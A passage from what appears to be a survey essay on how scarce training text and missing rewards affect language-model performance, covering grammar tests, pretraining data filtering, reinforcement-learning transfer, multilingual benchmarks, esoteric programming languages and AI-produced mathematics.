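Starting from a model already trained on many languages also helps. For two-billion-parameter models, this approach outperformed training from scratch until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few low-resource languages have that much text, so the approach is likely to remain useful for them.

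### Grammar that more text does not teach

More training text does not always help, even in English. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) uses BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. A score well below 50% means the model consistently gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

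They trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored below 50% on nine of the test's 67 constructions. For each of the nine, they then replaced 1% of the text with documents written by a larger model, which included about 3,000 sentences showing that construction, and trained the small model again. The table shows results for four of these constructions, along with results for models trained on a much larger amount of ordinary text.

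| Construction | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | Llama 3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | 100 million tokens, 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9% | 57.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| "It's himself that Robert blamed" | 37.2% | 36.2% | 49.6% | 78.9% |
| "There" with words such as "every" | 23.4% | 23.2% | 57.6% | 51.8% |
| Questions about part of a clause that serves as a subject | 40.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 52.2% |

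Training on a hundred times as much ordinary text fixed only the first of these problems. On sentences like "It's himself that Robert blamed", the small model improved early and then got worse as training continued. Adding targeted examples raised the score to 78.9%, far above that of a model more than 500 times larger. Thirty example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%.

Eight of the nine constructions improved, by between 12 and 49 percentage points. Of those eight, only four ended clearly above chance, while two finished near 50% and two remained below it. Adding the same amount of untargeted artificial text gave no such general improvement, but it moved individual scores by up to 11 points in either direction, so the smallest gains are less certain.

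The exception was a construction in which another noun stands between a reflexive pronoun and the subject it refers to, as in "The doctors who met Alice introduced themselves." Accuracy was 49.0% before the targeted examples were added and 46.0% after. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun distracts the model and that the model may need many more examples. The construction itself may be difficult, at least for a model of this size.

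The larger web sample presumably contained about a hundred times as many different examples of each construction, yet three of the four scores barely changed. So the share of the text that shows a pattern may matter as well as the number of examples, perhaps because a larger sample also contains more examples of competing patterns. Simple counts, like those used for facts, would not measure that share. The targeted sentences followed the same templates as the test, so the model may have learned those templates without learning the general rule.

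### Removing a subject before training

Experiments meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of models also show what happens when training data contains almost no text on a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove documents about areas of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

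The researchers tested the models on public questions about the removed subjects, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

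The filtered models also relearned the subject slowly. They withstood about 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training.

Supplying documents had a much quicker effect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when given the right summary. They lacked the facts but could still read and use a technical passage, presumably because they had learned to do so from text on other subjects.

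Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical text from the training data instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest, trained without that text, scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Its scores in other sciences and the humanities held up, and its biology scores fell only slightly.

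Removing whole medical documents from the training data raised the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the medical words and phrases, wherever they occurred, and keeping the rest of each document raised the loss to that of an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This suggests that models learn a great deal about a subject from passing mentions, which a count of documents on that subject would leave out.

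Training on related text can partly make up for missing data on a topic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories but withheld certain topics. A model trained without any stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" predicted those stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training. Transfer from related text probably helps most when a subject has little content unique to it. Stories about deadlines share most of their vocabulary and structure with other stories, while medicine has many terms and facts of its own.

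Roland and colleagues also removed four specialist subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) from a more realistic collection of text. They trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text grew with scale on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for medicine.

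The effect of leaving out data also appears in models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins. On one standard prediction task, increasing model size improved the filtered models' performance on viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' performance, but 99% as much on other proteins. Modest further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, although larger models needed more of it.

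The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size because a larger model can learn more from text on a subject, if its training data includes any. Filtered models also improve with size, but more slowly. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references predicts that the gap between common and rare topics widens in a similar way. The removal experiments are stronger evidence that differences in training text cause the gap, because each one compares models on the same subject.

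Removing text has less predictable effects on a model's behaviour than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document. If they are right, a shortage of text should create clearer gaps in a model's knowledge than in its behaviour.

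### Practising on mathematics and code

The other way to change what a model learns is to give it different practice tasks. If practice on checkable tasks improves everything else, a domain without an automatic checker is at less of a disadvantage. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, practice on mathematics greatly improved a small model's programming, which suggests that this can happen.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that the training method matters. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They trained another copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The first three tests below require reasoning, and the last measures how well a model follows instructions.

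| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation damaged its programming and instruction-following. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less, which may explain why the model forgot less. Some of the apparent transfer may only be practice at giving answers in the expected form. For example, the score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but the low starting score may partly reflect badly formatted answers.

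Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took more care over this problem and compared six kinds of task: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it. They trained separate copies of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, giving each copy 3,000 examples of a single kind of task. All six kinds had an automatic reward, although for science a small model assigned it by comparing answers with a reference.

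The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the practice came from another domain, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, tables and program prediction only when they practiced in that same domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, in which the models had seen much more of the first group. Every domain had a reward, so a missing reward cannot explain the difference. The result suggests that practice can bring out skills a model has partly learned from text, and that data-poor domains gain less from practice in other domains. But the researchers did not measure how much pretraining text each domain had, and the two groups also differ in format and perhaps in difficulty.

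Training a model on mathematics can make it worse at other tasks. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics improved modestly on other mathematics tests but little in other domains. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a kind of logic puzzle. Cheng, Hao and colleagues included the same kind of puzzle in the training data for their final models, which then solved some puzzles that the original models had failed even after many attempts.

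The effects of training also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data improved its programming but not its performance on every other task. The Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, which may explain some of the difference.

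Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used only one. If so, training would help tasks that need the strategies it favours and harm tasks that need the ones it suppresses, which would explain why the same practice has different effects across domains. The researchers identified the strategies by having a language model read the answers, which is an imperfect method.

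### From small models to large ones

The largest model any of these teams trained from scratch had eight billion parameters. Their findings on missing text are still likely to matter for larger models, because the gap on removed subjects grew with model size in medical text, specialist subjects and protein sequences. The gap should eventually stop growing as performance on well-covered subjects approaches its limit, but the experiments did not reach that point.

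The removal experiments are also extreme, since most data-poor domains have at least some text. Larger models tend to need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, and even a tiny model learned one difficult construction from 30 sentences. A large model may therefore do well in a domain that has too little text for a small model to learn it.

We have less reason to expect gains in mathematics and code to spread everywhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to their models' progress, then extended training to nearly twice the computation. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. Even over that short range, progress in a domain with a checker poorly predicted how quickly other abilities would improve.

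## Test scores across human languages

Comparing test scores across languages isolates the effect of training data better than comparing them across subjects, because a tester can ask the same question in English and in Amharic. Questions about chemistry and rural schools differ in more than the amount of training text on each subject. Testers can also compare languages in the largest models, which most researchers could not afford to retrain.

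Some languages have far more text than others. According to the World Bank, 19% of people speak English, but English accounts for 45% of web addresses and nearly 98% of scientific papers. In the Common Crawl figures that *M-GATE* uses, about 41% of web pages are in English and 0.0001% are in Fijian.

### Giving the same test in many languages

The usual way to test a model in other languages is to translate an English exam. A bad translation can make a question harder or impossible to answer, while a very literal one can make the question easier by repeating the wording of the passage it refers to. The content also stays centred on the English-speaking world. Writing new questions in each language avoids these problems, but the questions may then differ in difficulty between languages.

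Scores on translated exams also depend heavily on skills other than language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) ranked three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, as six separate entries. Their ranking on a multilingual mathematics test correlated strongly with their ranking on an English one (0.94), but hardly at all (−0.09) with users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

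A correlation across only six versions is weak evidence, but the models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted one model's errors on the mathematics questions and found that most came from faulty reasoning and few from misunderstanding the question. In French, Russian and Thai, every error was a reasoning error. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. So a developer could raise scores on such a test in a dozen languages just by making a model better at mathematics in English.

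Round-trip translation tests language more directly. The model translates an English text into another language and then back into English, and a judge compares the two English versions. The source text is the same for every language, and the judge only has to read English. *M-GATE* has three AI judges from different companies rate how much of the meaning survives on a scale from 1 to 5, then converts the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the same pairs. Their average ratings correlated with the AI judges' at 0.78, and agreement was just as good for low-resource languages.

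In a round-trip translation test, an error in the first translation can cancel an error in the translation back, and a low score does not show which translation failed. A low score may also mean that a meaning is hard to translate between English and the other language, however much text the model was trained on.

### The size of the gap

On *M-GATE*'s 50 hardest source sentences, 53 models averaged 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian.

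Skorobogat and colleagues made the task harder by translating each text through four languages and then back into English. A judge model deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passed if it scored at least 80. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate was 97.0% on chains of well-resourced languages and 59.2% on the two chains that included low-resource ones. The next best model on the low-resource chains, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 89.0% to 32.0%.

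These drops look large partly because losses accumulate along the chain. If each of the five translations were equally likely to preserve the meaning, a pass rate of 59.2% would correspond to about 90% per translation, compared with 99.4% on the well-resourced chains. The losses are probably uneven, however. One of the low-resource chains runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and most of its losses presumably happen in Quechua and Guarani.

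Other tests give models tasks other than translation in each language. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In one game, a player describes a word without using forbidden words, and in another, two players negotiate how to split a set of items. A program enforces the rules and scores the result, so nobody has to write reference answers in each language. The overall score, out of 100, is the share of games a model finishes without breaking the format, multiplied by a measure of how well it plays them.

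| Model | English | Finnish | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.8 | 61.6 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English. The two commercial models beat all seven open models in every official EU language. Of those languages, each open model did worst in either Irish or Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, so small differences mean little.

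The gap is also clear when models operate websites. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working sites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government portal, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. The database and the correct outcome of each task are the same in every language. The table shows the share of text-based tasks that each model completed, for five of the eight models tested.

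| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |

In one Bengali shopping task, the model found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the required range. It had completed the same task in English. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 4B, lost at most 6.7 points in any language, but only because its score had little room to fall from the 12.7% of tasks it completed in English.

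Monjur and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have widened the gap. On *M-GATE*, translation improved in all 27 comparisons when reasoning was turned on, by an average of 0.05. The models were also small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do in Amharic.

### What the comprehension gap measures

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, changed only the language of the passage that a model reads. They assembled 559 English articles with professional translations, covering 18 languages in all, and used 150 of the articles in their main experiment. Five models from different companies read a passage and answered a question about it. The question, the reference answer and the model's answer were always in English, so a model did not need to write in the other language.

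The score for each answer measures how far its words overlap with the reference answer. If p is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and r is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

The comprehension gap is the average F1 for English passages minus the average for passages in another language. On the more demanding questions, the English average was 0.456 and the gap for the 16 target languages together was 0.078, or about 17% of the English score. F1 measures shared wording, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly, and the gap does not mean that the models got 17% more questions wrong.

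Da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as a well-resourced baseline and found a gap of 0.061. The average gap was 0.077 with all 16 languages weighted equally, which leaves a net gap of 0.016 after subtracting the baseline. About four fifths of the average gap appears even in a language with plenty of text. The scoring may explain much of the Portuguese gap. A model that reads an English passage can reuse its words, which are likely to match the reference, while a model that reads a Portuguese passage has to choose the English words itself. The gap was largest on questions that ask for information stated in the passage or a simple reorganization of it, where copying helps most.

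The net gap is thus a better estimate of the effect of scarce text, and it is only about 4% of the Portuguese score, but it is an average over very different languages. Languages in lower resource classes tended to have larger gaps (the correlation between class and gap was −0.59), although Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing their origin, they preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference, compared with the 50% that would mean no difference.

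### Web text and its rivals

Across the 29 languages in *M-GATE*'s translation test, a language's average score has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. Text share therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation in average score between languages.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They altered English sentences slightly, for instance by swapping who did what to whom, then checked whether a model placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Models tended to be more accurate in languages with more text in CC-100, a public collection that several of them trained on. The correlation was 0.77 on a test set covering 200 languages and 0.73 on one covering 275.

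Text volume also predicts what models know about languages. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the grammar and sounds of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. GPT-4o, the best of the older models they tested, got 36.7% right, no better than always choosing the most common answer. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's location or family did.

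Several other differences between languages could produce these correlations.

**Writing system.** A language's script does not clearly explain its test scores. Fijian, Quechua and Guarani have the three lowest translation scores, and all use the Latin alphabet. Da Silva and Eicher also found no conclusive link between a non-Latin script and the comprehension gap. In ATLAS, however, languages that shared a script interfered with each other less, and few low-resource languages share a script with Chinese or Russian.

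The way a model splits words into tokens may also affect its scores, but this effect is harder to separate from that of text volume. Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens to suit the text they have. In the dialogue games, an English word took about 1.4 tokens on average and a Maltese word about 3. Michail and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages whose text splits into more tokens, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.79. Scarce text is only part of the reason some languages need more tokens, because long, complex words also split into more of them. Extra tokens cost users money, since companies charge by the token. Hakimov and colleagues calculated that the median language other than English costs 31% more to run and scores 10% lower.

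**Relatedness to English.** In the translation test, the correlation with text share is still 0.86 among the ten languages in English's own family, Indo-European, and 0.84 among the other 19. In the dialogue games, Irish, which is also Indo-European, has the lowest average of all 30 languages, at 38.4. Finnish, Turkish and Chinese are unrelated to English and average 56.2, 52.3 and 60.8.

**Test quality.** Faults in the tests may account for some of the odder scores. In the dialogue games, GPT-5.4 scored lowest in Romanian, at 74.1, and Claude Opus 4.8's lowest score in an EU language was 70.0, in Spanish, though both languages have plenty of text. An AI model translated the game files and a second one checked them. Native speakers reviewed only six languages, which did not include Romanian or Spanish. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero results to the program misreading valid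 moves. Such faults could easily be more common in languages that the translating model handles less well.

**Investment by developers.** Richer countries produce more web text and have more paying customers, so companies have more reason to collect data and hire speakers for their languages. Such effort can help even when a language has little web text. Maltese makes up about 0.003% of Common Crawl but averages 0.74 in translation, far above the trend. *M-GATE* suggests that the reason is Maltese's status as an official EU language, which gives it a large supply of carefully translated documents. Later training seems to matter too. For one embedding model whose developer disclosed its data, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of matched text pairs per language in the final stage of training (0.62 to 0.68) than with the amount of pretraining text (0.34 to 0.55).

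Text volume therefore holds up fairly well as an explanation against script and language family, but it can't be separated from investment, because no study here measures what companies spend on each language. In the dialogue games, the amount of web text in a language correlated at 0.72 with the open models' scores, but at only 0.03 with GPT-5.4's and 0.06 with Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.4 scored around 90 in most languages, which left little variation to explain, but Claude Opus 4.8's scores had more room to vary and showed no relationship either. Either extra text or better transfer could explain these weak correlations, as with the large models on *DeepSEA*.

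### Whether the gap is closing

*M-GATE* includes models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, the trend in average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

Part of that narrowing occurs because scores cannot go above 1. Languages at 0.82 can gain at most 0.18, while languages at 0.33 can gain 0.67. If a new model halved the shortfall from a perfect score in every language, high-resource languages would rise from 0.82 to 0.91 and low-resource ones from 0.33 to about 0.67. The gap between the two groups would fall by half, even though both had made up the same proportion of their shortfall.

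Comparing shortfalls avoids this effect. The high-resource shortfall fell by about 17%, from 0.18 to 0.15, and the low-resource shortfall fell by about 27%, from 0.67 to 0.49. Low-resource languages did improve faster, but the difference was much smaller than the score gains of 0.18 and 0.03 suggest. Their shortfall was 3.7 times the high-resource shortfall at the start and 3.3 times at the end. The trend is also based on different models from different companies, with few from before 2025, so it does not show how any one company's models have changed.

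GPT-5.4's result in Maltese is good evidence that a model can reach parity in a language with very little public text. It supports the optimistic view that larger models and better transfer are closing the gap and that the remaining languages will follow. But size alone doesn't explain such results. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5 across the dialogue games, while Gemma 4, with 26 billion, averaged 50.3. Among embedding models, accuracy rose with size within the Qwen3 family, but the largest Qwen3 model, with eight billion parameters, scored below LaBSE, which has less than a tenth as many. Newer models don't always perform more evenly across languages either. The gap was wider for GPT-6 Luna than for GPT-5.6 Luna in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and slightly narrower in Amharic.

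Transfer also helps some abilities more than others. A model that reasons in English can apply an improvement in mathematics to any question it understands, but better reasoning does not supply Quechua words. On the low-resource translation chains, DeepSeek V3.2 passed 1.0% of texts without extended reasoning and 7.2% with it, so it still failed on more than 90% of them.

On a pessimistic reading, the gap moves to smaller languages and harder tasks as models master the current tests. The evidence on smaller languages is fairly strong. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, but only 40.0% on the chain with Quechua and Guarani. Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers and several written varieties, typically scored 10% to 20% below each embedding model's average across languages. Test design probably hides the worst cases. *M-GATE*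 accepts only languages with a settled written standard, which rules out Kurdish and would rule out many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

The evidence on harder tasks is weaker. da Silva and Eicher sorted their questions into six levels, and the gap did not grow steadily with difficulty. *M-GATE* also has a grammar test on which most models do little better than chance, but linguists wrote different trick sentences for each language, so the scores cannot show whether models do worse in low-resource languages. Models also do poorly on the Polish and Japanese sentences, but they catch most ordinary grammatical errors.

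Task length is a more plausible explanation, because small differences in accuracy add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Urdu, it will complete a 20-step task without error 82% of the time in English and 67% in Urdu. The website tasks allow 30 or 40 actions, which may be why even fairly capable models lost 10 points or more. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models short and long versions of the same tasks in each language.

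Some of the gap on long tasks may come from too little practice. Monjur and colleagues trained two open models on 450 of their website tasks in all five languages, rewarding actions that had the same effect as a reference solution. Both models improved by around 5% on new tasks and gained more in the four low-resource languages than in English. The training added both a reward and a small amount of text, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the models had lacked.

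## Test scores across kinds of work

Most comparisons between kinds of work don't show whether scores differ because of scarce text or missing reward either. Python has an enormous amount of public code, and a computer can test whether that code works, so either could explain high scores in Python. The useful cases are kinds of work that have plenty of text but are hard for a computer to check, or that have little text but are easy to check.

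| Kind of work | Training text | How testers check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare programming languages | Very little | A program runs the code |
| Open problems in mathematics | Plenty on the subject, but no solution to copy | Experts read the proof, or a program verifies it |
| Research tasks in major sciences | Plenty | An AI judge follows a marking guide |
| Freelance projects | Varies by trade | Judges compare the result with a professional's |
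| Forecasting | Plenty of background, but no answers | Events settle the question later |

### Rare programming languages

A checkable result is not enough for models to do well in every programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which have deliberately strange designs. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. On GitHub, the main site for public code, about 685,000 projects are tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

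The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems, even with the language's documentation and five rounds of error messages. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

The problems were the same in every language, so they cannot explain the drop. It could instead come from the languages' strange designs, which make code hard to write however much of it a model has seen. Scores across the five languages also do not follow the amount of public code. The best score in each language was 11.2% in Befunge-98 (86 tagged projects), 6.2% in Brainfuck (2,028) and zero in Whitespace (125).

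In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota avoided this problem by choosing Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages of ordinary design. They translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages and tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models passed 59% to 89% of the tasks in Java and Python, 27% to 84% in five less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Even those five less common languages have tens or hundreds of thousands of public projects. *CangjieBench* (2026), a set of 248 tasks in another new language, similarly notes that Lua and R have long histories and still appear in training text.

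Giagnorio and colleagues then added text. They continued the pretraining of open models on code from 2,159 Gleam projects and 262 MoonBit projects, which raised the pass rate to about 15%. This kind of training works best on a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions. To add that ability cheaply, they took a base model's parameters after the extra pretraining, M′, and added the difference between the published instruction-following model and the original base model:

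M′ + (M_instruct − M_base)

The combined model passed more than 25% of the tasks, which is good evidence that scarce text caused much of the failure. But both languages were still changing, so some of the models' errors may have come from outdated rules. The four models are also old now.

Newer models can work around the shortage. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs over many steps. The agents could run their code any number of times before submitting it. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the esoteric languages, including all 80 in Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. The table combines GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results from both studies.

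| Setup | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 6.2% |
| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Agent free to write programs that generate Brainfuck | 98.8% |

Unlimited testing helped a good deal, but transfer from a familiar language helped more. GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, so it could keep track of memory cells with named variables. Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this method on its own. On one problem, it wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then a Python program whose 24,500 bytes of output passed every test. JavaScript and Rust worked almost as well as Python for GPT-5.4, so any language the model knew well would probably work.

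Weaker agents with the same tools mostly failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% across the four languages, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. Describing the successful strategy in words barely helped. Providing a small library of working Python code helped much more, raising the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5. A checker therefore does little for a model that cannot act on its results.

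This approach is possible because a program can translate Python into Brainfuck exactly, and an interpreter immediately shows whether the result runs. Few data-poor domains allow either exact translation or immediate automatic checking. For example, a model cannot write a Python program that generates good Quechua, and no interpreter can check whether the Quechua is good.

### Open problems in mathematics

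In October 2026 OpenAI released the results of running an unreleased model on open mathematics problems (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems the model attempted, a total reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, lists a faster method of multiplying matrices and a proof that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

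No training text contains the solution to an open problem, so the model cannot have recalled these results. A model therefore doesn't need to have seen a particular answer to produce it. Text may still matter, because mathematics has a vast written record of definitions, methods and finished proofs. Mathematics also offers checkable practice tasks, so success there cannot show whether text or reward matters more.

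Mathematics also varies in how easy it is to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems whose solutions are hard to verify without expert review. A proof translated into Lean can be checked quickly. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, the model found arguments for ten long-open problems using about $2,000 worth of computation in total, and only afterwards wrote them out in Lean. It evidently did not need Lean to find these arguments, though checkers may have played a part in its training.

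About 45% of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean code, because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Errors in the remaining unchecked papers are harder to find, but the withdrawals do not mean those papers are worse.

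Lean verifies only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper's title. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything. Even in mathematics, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

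### One success and steady success

A checker can also help after training, by picking out the good answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chances that at least one of four attempts is right, and that all four are right, are

at least one: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

all four: p⁴

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each attempt right, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 94%, and the chance that all four are right is 6%. Where a program can identify the correct attempt, users get a success rate close to 94%. Where nobody can, any one attempt still has a 50% chance of being right, and users can't trust the model unchecked unless the chance of all four being right is high. A model with the same underlying ability in two domains will therefore be much more useful in the one where answers can be checked.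 OpenAI could publish results on 9% of its problems and leave out the rest, but a translation with one page in eleven right would be useless if nobody could tell which pages were right.

The difference between answering correctly once and doing so consistently matters on easy questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. One of the 18 models had a consistent score 80.1 points below its best-case score.

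These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The kinds of failure are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. Guo and colleagues likewise found that misread scenes caused most failures on their visual test. A program could mark answers to a mug-counting question once someone had labelled the picture, so the impossibility of automatic checking is a poor explanation for these failures. Developers may have built too few such tasks, or the models may have seen too few pictures labelled with the relevant details.

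### Work that is harder to check

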